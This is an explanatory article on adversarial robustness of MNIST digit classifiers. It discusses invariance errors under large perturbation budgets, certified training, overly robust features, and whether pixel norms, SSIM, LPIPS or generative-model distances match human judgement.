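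In general, a budget below ε*(x) allows sensitivity errors, while a classifier that meets the robustness goal for a budget at or above ε*(x) is certain to make an invariance error. The second outcome is worse, because a classifier trained with a small budget might still read the speckled image correctly even though training didn't require it, whereas one trained with a large budget must misread some image to pass the robustness test.

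The limit also varies from digit to digit, so any common budget will be too large for some and needlessly small for others.

The conflict comes from requiring a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of the original. A classifier that answered exactly as people do would make neither error, but a standard test that allows large perturbations would count it as wrong whenever it correctly recognised that an image had become a different digit.

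### How often classifiers gave the new digit

Tramèr and colleagues tested six classifiers on the digits that their program had altered and people had relabelled. One was an undefended ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Another, the L0-sparse classifier, keeps only a few components of a Fourier transform to resist changes to a small number of pixels. Schott and colleagues built the next two, ABS and Binary ABS, from a separate model of each digit. The last two use Madry and colleagues' adversarial training.

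The robust accuracy columns show how often each classifier kept the original label under attacks meant to fool it. The other columns show how often it gave the new label on digits that people had relabelled.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels (L0) | New label, L0 | Robust accuracy, 0.3 (L∞) | New label, 0.3 | New label, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
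| L0-sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Madry's, L∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 16%* |
| Madry's, L2 of 2 | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks changes that the classifier was never meant to withstand. Madry's L∞ network, for example, was not built for L0 edits, so its result on those images doesn't count as a successful attack on the defence. The training may still have had a side effect, since this network gave the new label on 56% of the images, compared with 80% for the undefended network.

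The two classifiers that best resisted L∞ attacks at 0.3 were Madry's L∞ network and Binary ABS, and neither gave the new label to any relabelled digit at that budget. Binary ABS misses these changes because it rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, so a new stroke with a brightness of 0.3 or 0.4 on a black background disappears before classification starts.

ABS doesn't round, but its use of squared distance has a similar effect. If an edit adds a stroke with a brightness of 0.3, each pixel of the stroke is 0.3 from a drawing without it and 0.7 from a drawing with it. The squares are 0.09 and 0.49, so the old digit still fits better. The new digit fits better only when the stroke's brightness is above 0.5, unless ABS can redraw one of the digits to fit the altered image better. ABS can therefore disagree with people about pale strokes, even though Golan and colleagues found that it can agree with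 them about strange images.

In L0, resistance to attack doesn't predict agreement with people nearly as well. Binary ABS resisted the 25-pixel attack best, but it gave the new label more often than the L0-sparse classifier did. ABS was slightly more robust than Madry's L2 network and gave the new label about twice as often. All five defended classifiers agreed with people less often than the undefended one, but they differ from it in design as well as in robustness.

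The L∞ percentages also come from very few images. The published figures are consistent with 55 relabelled digits for L0 and 21 for L∞ at 0.3, the counts in the success-rate table, but not with the 48 and 14 given in the earlier paper's text. For example, one image in 21 rounds to 5%, but no whole number of images out of 14 does. The researchers evidently tested the classifiers on every digit whose most common reading had changed, including some on which fewer than 70% of readers agreed.

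At 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label on seven of 21 digits, ABS on three and Madry's L∞ network on none. The gap between the undefended network and ABS could easily be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the undefended network and Madry's, because if those two were equally good, the same one would do better on all seven digits only about once in 64 times.

The undefended network agreed with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4, which makes the smaller budget look like the stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues explain that both sets contain only digits that people had relabelled, and that a smaller change is less likely to alter the classifier's answer. Per 100 attempted edits, the larger budget caused more mistakes, as expected. The undefended network failed to follow people's new label on 14 digits at 0.3 and 18 at 0.4, and Binary ABS failed on 21 and 34.

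The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the baseline gave the new label on 54% of the L0 digits and on none of the L∞ digits at 0.3. ABS scored 58% on the L0 digits in both papers, which was higher than the earlier baseline but lower than the later one. Some of the defended classifiers' figures also changed between the papers. At 0.3, ABS went from 0% to 14% and the L0-sparse classifier from 0% to 19%. Neither paper explains the differences.

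### One design trained at different budgets

Tramèr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping Madry's network design fixed and changing only the L∞ budget used in training, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. They tested the networks on the relabelled digits, and those trained with larger budgets gave the new human label less often.

The same trend appeared in L0. The classifiers were trained on L1 budgets as a stand-in, because L1 also favours changes to a few pixels. As the L1 budget rose from 5 to 10 to 15, accuracy under a 25-pixel attack rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, while agreement with people on relabelled digits fell.

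Adversarial training can cause errors on larger changes than it protects against. A network trained at 0.2 keeps only 6% accuracy under attack at 0.3, yet it makes more invariance errors than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or 0.4.

At the usual budget of 0.3, people saw a new digit in only 21% of the program's edited images and 26% of the handmade ones, and the program's figure may be as low as 14% under the 70% rule. One could argue that this budget is mostly harmless, that it could be reasonable to expect a classifier to keep its answer on the remaining three quarters or so, and that the tests need only a few labels corrected.

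The success rates are lower bounds, since a better editor might relabel more digits at the same budget. Tramèr and colleagues also report that training even at budgets below 0.1 made networks more prone to invariance errors. No one has shown that people misread digits at budgets that small, so wrong labels in the training images probably can't explain the increase.

That finding is limited because the relabelled digits had changed by 0.3 or 0.4, which is beyond the budget of a network trained at 0.1. Such a network resisted changes up to 0.1 as intended but became worse at recognising larger changes. All the networks also classified the same few dozen images, so an unusual image would affect every point on the curve. The evidence better supports the claim that adversarial training at small budgets has a side effect than the claim that small-budget tests use wrong labels.

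Engstrom and colleagues found it hard to make an adversarially trained network give nearly the same scores to two images that people label differently, whereas other researchers had found this easy with ordinary networks. This result, which Tramèr and colleagues discuss, is compatible with the previous finding despite seeming to contradict it, because two images can get quite different scores and still have the same highest-scoring digit.

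### A certified network that disagreed with people

Invariance errors are most striking in a network with a proof of robustness, because the proof guarantees the error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained such a network in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) by combining interval bounds with a tighter kind of bound. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, they could not verify the correct answer for 12.06% of the MNIST test digits, which leaves a certified accuracy of about 87.9%. At 0.3, the unverified share was 7.02%.

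Tramèr and colleagues ran the trained network on all 100 images that their program had made at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The network gave 96 of them their original label. It matched the human label on 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%), and on only 12% of the 50 handmade images.

Both figures depend almost entirely on how often the edits changed what people saw. The program's edits did so in 37 of 100 images, leaving 63 in which people still saw the original digit. The hand edits worked 88% of the time, leaving 12%. Always giving the original label would have scored about the same. The network kept giving that label even when people saw a different digit, so it wasn't guessing, although the introduction calls the 12% "no better than chance".

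The defended classifier gave a different label from the original on only four of the program's images, so it can rarely have recognised a new digit. People relabelled 37 of the images. If they still saw the original digit in the other 63, the classifier's 63 matches with human labels mean that it gave the new label on at most two of the 37. The undefended ResNet-18 did so on about 19.

Zhang and colleagues' proof is correct. It shows that the network returns the original label for every perturbation within the budget, and the 96% is consistent with that. Calling the result robust accuracy is a mistake because it assumes that the original label stays correct for all of those perturbations.

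The guarantee even makes it possible to count invariance errors without running the network. Let C(ε) be the certified accuracy and F(ε) the share of test digits that some change within the budget can relabel. Any digit in both groups has an altered version that people read as a new digit while the network provably answers with the old one. The share of such digits is at least

C(ε) + F(ε) − 1

At 0.4, C is 87.9% and F is 88%, so the minimum is about 76% of the test digits. The estimate of F comes from only 50 hand edits, so the true minimum could be from about 64% to 82%.

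### Why the test set doesn't reveal the problem

A network that ignores visible strokes can still do well on ordinary digits, because the strokes it ignores hardly ever occur in the dataset, where nearly all ink is close to full brightness. No writer produced an 8 with its left side at 0.4 of full brightness and its right side at 0.6. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large set of digits prepared the way MNIST was might not contain their altered images.

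A network also can't fit the training data if that requires giving two answers to one image. Yang and colleagues found no such conflicts at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 conflicts are apparently too rare to prevent robust training.

These networks also do well on new test digits, which fitting the training digits does not by itself explain. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the data must contain "overly robust" features, which predict the label well and withstand large changes but do not determine which digit people see.

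Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 has a lot of ink, so in MNIST a high count is fairly good evidence of an 8. But people can write an 8 with a fine pen, and writing a 1 with a thick marker doesn't make it an 8. Changing each pixel by at most 0.4 can't push a solid-ink pixel below 0.5 or a black background pixel above it.

Grey pixels make the count less stable than this suggests. By the rough averages used earlier, about 100 pixels in a digit are brighter than 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can raise or lower that number by about 32. Real networks presumably use more elaborate features than this count.

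### A model of overly robust features

Tramèr and colleagues built an artificial task in which the effect is easy to calculate. Each example belongs to one of two classes, z = 1 or z = −1, and has d + 2 features:

x1 = z/2

x2 = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

x3 to x(d+2) = random values from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

The human label is the sign of x1, so x1 alone defines the class. The constant k controls how well the other features predict the class. In the real world, k is high. At k = 100, x2 matches the class only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

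Curating a dataset removes unusual examples, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x2 matches the class about 99% of the time. Labellers also make mistakes with a small probability δ.

A classifier that looks only at the sign of x2 is right about 99% of the time on the curated data. The published bound leaves out mistakes in the recorded labels, which lower this accuracy by roughly δ. Since x2 is always 1 or −1, no change of 0.99 or less can flip its sign. A tester would therefore find about 99% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.99.

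But x1 is only 0.5 or −0.5, so a change slightly larger than 0.5 reverses the human label. For every example that the classifier labels correctly, an attacker can make it disagree with people by changing x1 this much and leaving x2 alone. At the same budget, the classifier is about 99% robust by the standard test but, in the worst case, never agrees with people.

The model also shows why robust training would lead a classifier to rely on a feature like x2. At any budget above 0.5, an attacker can reverse x1 and make a classifier that relies on it fail, so a classifier can score well only by relying on x2.

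Tramèr and colleagues also use the model to explain sensitivity errors, but their argument has a gap. They claim that the most accurate ordinary classifier adds up the many weak features from x3 onwards, so that tiny changes to all of them can reverse its answer. But x1 gives the class exactly, and the recording mistakes don't depend on the other features. The most accurate classifier therefore needs only x1, and it resists every change below 0.5. The argument would work if the random mistakes were in x1 itself, or if x1 were hard to learn, which the researchers mention as an alternative. The result about x2 doesn't depend on this argument.

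In the model, a classifier based on x1 passes every test up to 0.5, but training usually rewards a wide margin as well as a correct answer. An attack of size ε leaves x1 with a margin of 0.5 − ε and x2 with a margin of 1 − ε. The margin of x1 is therefore 50% of x2's with no attack, 44% at a budget of 0.1 and 29% at 0.3. Training could shift gradually towards x2 long before x1 becomes useless. This could explain why training below 0.1 would cause harm, but nobody seems to have tested it on digits.

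### Rotating and shifting digits during training

If x2 were random in the training data, no classifier could learn to rely on it. Data augmentation applies this idea to real images by adding copies of the training examples, altered in ways that shouldn't change their labels. A 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation or shift, so a network trained on such copies can't rely on features that exist only because the dataset's makers centred every digit.

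Tramèr and colleagues combined augmentation with adversarial training. For each digit, the attacker tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the image that fooled the network most. Training with a budget of 0.25 or more worked only if they first trained the network to resist changes of up to 0.2 and then raised the budget by 0.05 every five passes over the data.

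At a perturbation budget of 0.4, networks trained with rotation and shifting gave relabelled digits the new human label more often than networks trained without them. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the budget grew. Part of the accuracy these networks lose comes from images that no longer show the original digit, so that part should not count against the method as it would in an ordinary comparison.

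The improvement was only partial, and when the training budget was large, the augmented networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. One likely reason is that rotating and shifting a digit doesn't change the brightness of its strokes, so a network can learn to handle every position and angle and still ignore a stroke with a brightness of 0.4. The relabelling program builds its new digits by rotating and shifting training examples, so augmentation may help more against this program than against a person with an image editor.

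### Training on relabelled digits

Another approach is to add relabelled digits to the training set. Rauter and colleagues tried this with Madry's design and the 500 digits their ten readers had labelled. They tested the networks on 100 of Tramèr and colleagues' handmade images, so their study is a partial replication.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Original label under PGD at 0.3 | Human label on handmade images |
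|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

In a newly trained pair of networks, adversarial training lowered agreement with people by about 22 points, which supports the main finding from 2020. With 100 images per test, that drop is too large to be chance. Smaller differences, such as the one between 67% and 71%, may be due to chance.

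Training on both kinds of image at once recovered 13 of the 22 points but lost about ten points of resistance to PGD. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the resulting network would make the fewest errors if between 43% and 90% of the attacked images were relabelled digits. Ordinary adversarial training would do better below that range, and an undefended network would do better above it.

The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the same network had reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the handmade images, close to the better of the two single-purpose networks on each test. Choosing the best round by its test results makes a method look better than it is, so a fair estimate would need a separate set of handmade images.

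The labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with the program's own labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, worse than guessing. With human labels it stayed at 95.0%. The need for human labels makes the method expensive, and 500 examples cover very few of the ways one digit can turn into another.

### MNIST tests since 2020

Researchers still measure robustness on MNIST against the original labels. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reviews earlier comparisons at L∞ budgets of up to 0.4, in which interval training gave better accuracy under attack than adversarial training. At 0.4, a higher score largely means that a network gives the original label to more of the images that can be altered so that people see a different digit.

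Progress at 0.3 has the same side effect on a smaller scale. *CTBENCH* (2024) notes that an earlier benchmark had a best certified accuracy of 89%, while more recent methods exceed 93%. If people can be made to see a new digit in 26% of cases, the formula C + F − 1 puts the share of digits with a guaranteed invariance error at 15% or more for the older result and 19% or more for the newer ones. Once certified accuracy is above 74%, each further point raises this minimum by a point. (The 26% comes from 13 of 50 hand edits, so these minimums could be off by ten points or more.)

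Photographs have the same problem at much smaller perturbation budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network at 8/255 no longer fitted their original labels. The only judges were three team members and GPT-4.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work on certified training focus on larger budgets, where newer methods have improved least over older ones. Their advice isn't specific to digits, but on MNIST, going above the usual budget of 0.3 would mean returning to 0.4, where edits made by hand changed the digit people saw 88% of the time.

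## Can another measure of distance mark the human limit better than pixel norms?

Pixel norms can give a few harmless specks and a new stroke the same size, so a different measure might mark the human limit better. Sharif and colleagues set two tests for any measure D with a budget ε:

sufficiency: if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, then x′ looks like x

necessity: if x′ looks like x, then D(x, x′) ≤ ε

A perturbation budget fails if it includes images that no longer look like the original. It also fails if it leaves out harmless changes, because a classifier can then pass the robustness test and still misread them. "Look like" could mean that people notice no difference, but the human limit depends only on whether they read the same digit.

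Hand-edited digits have already shown that norms fail the sufficiency test at commonly used budgets. A small shift is enough to show that norms also fail the necessity test.

### Moving a digit by two pixels

Suppose a 1 is an upright stroke 20 pixels high, with brightness 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 across each row. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes four pixels in each row by 0.5. The squared changes add up to 1 per row and 20 overall, so the L2 size is √20, or about 4.5. Moving it by two pixels gives squared changes of 3 per row and an L2 size of √60, or about 7.7. Adding a solid bar eight pixels long and three thick turns the 1 into a 7, and that change has an L2 size of √24, or about 4.9.

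| Change to the 1 | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it by one pixel | 80 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Move it by two pixels | 120 | 7.7 | 1 |
| Add a bar, making a 7 | 24 | 4.9 | 1 |

An L2 budget would have to be at least 7.7 to include the 1 that moved by two pixels and below 4.9 to exclude the 7, so no L2 budget can do both for this image. The same is true of L0. An L∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker draw anything.

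A two-pixel shift would hardly matter to someone reading a digit, and Tramèr and colleagues assumed that even a six-pixel shift would leave the label unchanged. Yet shifting this 1 by a single pixel changes the image by an L2 distance slightly above 4.33, the average distance from an MNIST 1 to the nearest digit of another class.

Photographs have the same problem. In two examples from Sharif and colleagues, slightly shifting and rotating a small photograph changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values and moved it an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from the original.

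### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns in small windows instead of single pixels. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, use a window of 11 by 11 pixels around every pixel. If μ is the mean brightness in a window, σ the standard deviation and σxy the covariance between the two images, the window's score is the product of three factors:

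brightness: (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

contrast: (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

structure: (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

The small constants prevent division by zero. SSIM is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Sharif and colleagues found pairs of pictures that have high SSIM scores but show different things. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face. Adding noise to the original pictures gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87. SSIM therefore rated a different animal as closer than the same animal with noise, and no threshold can correct that. It also fails the necessity test, since a slightly shifted and rotated photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original.

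Digits could be an especially bad case for SSIM because so much of the image is black. A window that is black in both images scores exactly 1. If a faint haze raises half of the background pixels to 0.1, then with the usual constants (0.0001 for C1 and 0.0009 for C2), the brightness factor in an empty window falls to about 0.04 and the contrast factor to about 0.26, so the window's score drops to about 0.01. Half of the windows on the 1 above contain no ink, so the hazy 1 scores about 0.5 at best. The bar that turns the original into a 7 affects at most 30% of the windows, so the 7 should score about 0.7 or more. By this rough calculation, SSIM rates the 7 as more similar to the original than the hazy 1.

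Rozsa and colleagues deal with shifts by aligning the images first. Their perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) finds the shift, rotation or change of perspective that best matches the altered image to the original, and then computes SSIM. In one of their examples, an attacked 9 that a network classified as a 4 scored 0.979. But their definition sets no limit on rotation, so PASS could rate a 6 as very similar to a 9, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A search that starts from the unrotated image may never find that match, but then PASS would distinguish the two digits only because the search failed.

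### Distances learned by networks

Another approach runs both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses. The best-known measure of this kind is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how easily people could perceive several kinds of attack on photographs. LPIPS matched people's judgements better than L2 did, even with an untrained network.

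Attackers can fool this network too. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes changes of at most 0.05 per colour value that leave a photograph looking the same but produce a large LPIPS distance, so LPIPS fails the necessity test. A version trained to resist such changes kept the distance small. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) takes two distorted copies of a picture, makes an imperceptible change to the one that a measure ranks as closer to the original, and checks whether the ranking flips.

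A learned distance could pass all of these tests and still mark the wrong limit for digits, because the evidence for LPIPS is about whether people notice a change. People notice changes long before they misread anything. In the 2025 survey of 330 people, each participant saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked at different L∞ budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports that people almost always missed the smallest changes, of 1/255. They detected most changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, or about 0.03. (Asking them to name the birds would have been hopeless, since the photographs came from a set of 200 species.)

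Harding and colleagues' participants correctly named 82.7% of hazy digits at an average budget of about 0.378, twelve times 8/255. The images were very different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is too large to ignore. The survey suggests that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful. By that standard, the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 would be far too large, even if people could read the digits easily.

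The right test depends on what the attacker has to get past. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* assumes that a human inspector removes suspicious images before they reach the classifier. Asking people to name the digit is much too lenient a test for that case, because an image can look suspicious and still be readable. Without an inspector, visible haze does the attacker no harm, and the test only has to check whether the digit is still the same.

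### A separate budget for each image

Since the human limit varies from digit to digit, Sharif and colleagues suggest giving every image its own threshold. They point out that this would require either a reliable way to set the thresholds automatically or people to judge every image. Even perfect thresholds would exclude some images that people can still recognise. For example, the 1 above needs an L2 budget below 4.9 to exclude the 7, but that budget also excludes the same 1 moved by two pixels.

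*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* directly tested how strong a perturbation must be for each person to notice it, rather than how strong it must be to make a digit unreadable. Participants chose the strengths they found just noticeable on three photographs. The analysis covers 42 of the 68 people recruited, after the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

One change to a photograph of a cat altered 288 red values scattered at random, and another altered 288 around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, so if any of these norms matched human perception, people would notice both at the same strength. The median strength at which people noticed the change was 62 brightness levels for the scattered values and 37 for the eyes. Giving each photograph its own threshold can't explain the difference, because both changes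 were to the same photograph. Structural similarity and distances inside a deep network didn't fit people's judgements either. The rarely used L3 norm fit best.

A budget can also depend on the direction of a change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a measure called projected displacement, which gives each image a set of unsafe directions based on nearby data. A change counts as large if it aligns closely with one of these directions.

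In a simplified version for the 1, the only unsafe direction is adding the bar that makes it a 7, and the measure is how far a change moves the image in that direction. Adding the whole bar scores 4.9. An FGSM haze at a budget of 0.3 might brighten 12 of the bar's 24 pixels, which scores 12 × 0.3 / √24, or about 0.7. The measure correctly ranks the bar above the haze, while L2 ranks the haze higher, at around 6.3 compared with 4.9 for the bar.

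The result depends on how complete the list of unsafe directions is, though. If the list contained only the 7, an attacker could turn the 1 into a 4 and get a low score. On photographs, projected displacement separated safe changes from unsafe ones about as well as DreamSim, a learned perceptual measure.

### Changes made through a generative model

An attacker can change the code from which a generative network, like those in ABS, generates the digit, instead of changing pixels directly. Small changes to the code should alter the handwriting without adding haze.

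Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on MNIST and showed 50 digits to ten people. They asked whether each altered digit made sense, whether it resembled the original, and whether anything in it supported the classifier's wrong answer. Every answer was favourable for their own method. For PGD images, people judged that 76.7% made sense, 66.8% resembled the original, and only 42.7% had nothing in them to support the wrong answer.

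The PGD attack was on an adversarially trained network, and the result suggests that people often did see some trace of the network's answer, although they were asked to look for one. The perfect scores are harder to interpret. If all ten people judged all 50 digits, each question received 500 answers without exception. Papernot and colleagues' participants, by contrast, said that 2.6% of unaltered digits were not digits, so the questionnaire may not have been very sensitive.

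Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, blend the code of one digit with that of another:

new code = (1 − λ) × original code + λ × other code

λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, a small network misclassified about 44% of the resulting digits. Ten students compared ten original digits with seven altered versions of each, one per method, and rated their similarity from 1 to 4. Blends with λ = 0.1 were rated most similar, and those with λ = 0.3 still averaged above 3, while digits from the four rival methods mostly averaged below 2.

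Nobody asked the students which digit they saw. A 4 blended with a 9 could look very similar to the original and still read as a 9, in which case the network would be right to call it a 9, even though that counts as an error. The ratings also don't help to choose between measures, because the blends scored better than the rival methods on both SSIM and mean squared error (the squared L2 size divided by the number of pixels), and the students favoured the blends too.

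Distance between codes has the same two problems as distance between pixels. If small steps in the code turn a 4 into a 9, someone still has to decide where it stops being a 4. And a network trained only on centred digits may be unable to generate off-centre ones, so the shifted 1 could again fall outside the budget.

### Why a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable for a measure that always agrees with people, so that images they read as the same digit as x are always closer to x than the rest. Anyone who had such a measure could build a perfect classifier in three steps:

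1. Choose one clear example of each digit, ten images in all.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each example.
3. Answer with the digit of the closest example.

If people read the new image as a 3, they read the example 3 the same way and the other nine examples differently. The example 3 must then be the closest, so the classifier answers "3". This works for any readable image, however much an attacker has changed it. (It doesn't work for unreadable images, because the classifier always answers with one of the ten digits.)

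Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define a distance that is 0 if it assigns two images the same digit and 1 if it doesn't. This distance always matches human judgement, but it can't measure how close an attack came to changing the digit.

The lemma doesn't rule out an approximate measure. A network that classifies 99% of ordinary digits correctly already provides one, through the same rule of 0 and 1. But good average performance doesn't guarantee that a measure is right about attacked images, which are the ones a tester needs it for. This measure would be wrong about the attacked digits that the network misclassifies.

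A measure could also be valid only near the data. The classifier in the proof compares a new image with ten fixed examples, which may be in very different handwriting, but a robustness test compares an altered digit only with its own original. A measure that worked only for comparing a digit with its original wouldn't provide a perfect classifier, because a new handwritten digit has no known original.

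For example, a tester could allow any shift of up to two pixels followed by an L∞ change of up to 0.1. That would include the shifted 1 and might exclude every relabelled digit, though nobody seems to have tried to relabel digits with changes that small. The rule would still exclude the same 1 written with a thicker pen. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures doesn't automatically help. If an image has to meet only one of two conditions, a single insufficient condition lets in bad images, and if it has to meet both, a single unnecessary one keeps out good images. Until someone finds a better measure, they recommend that researchers also test altered images on people.
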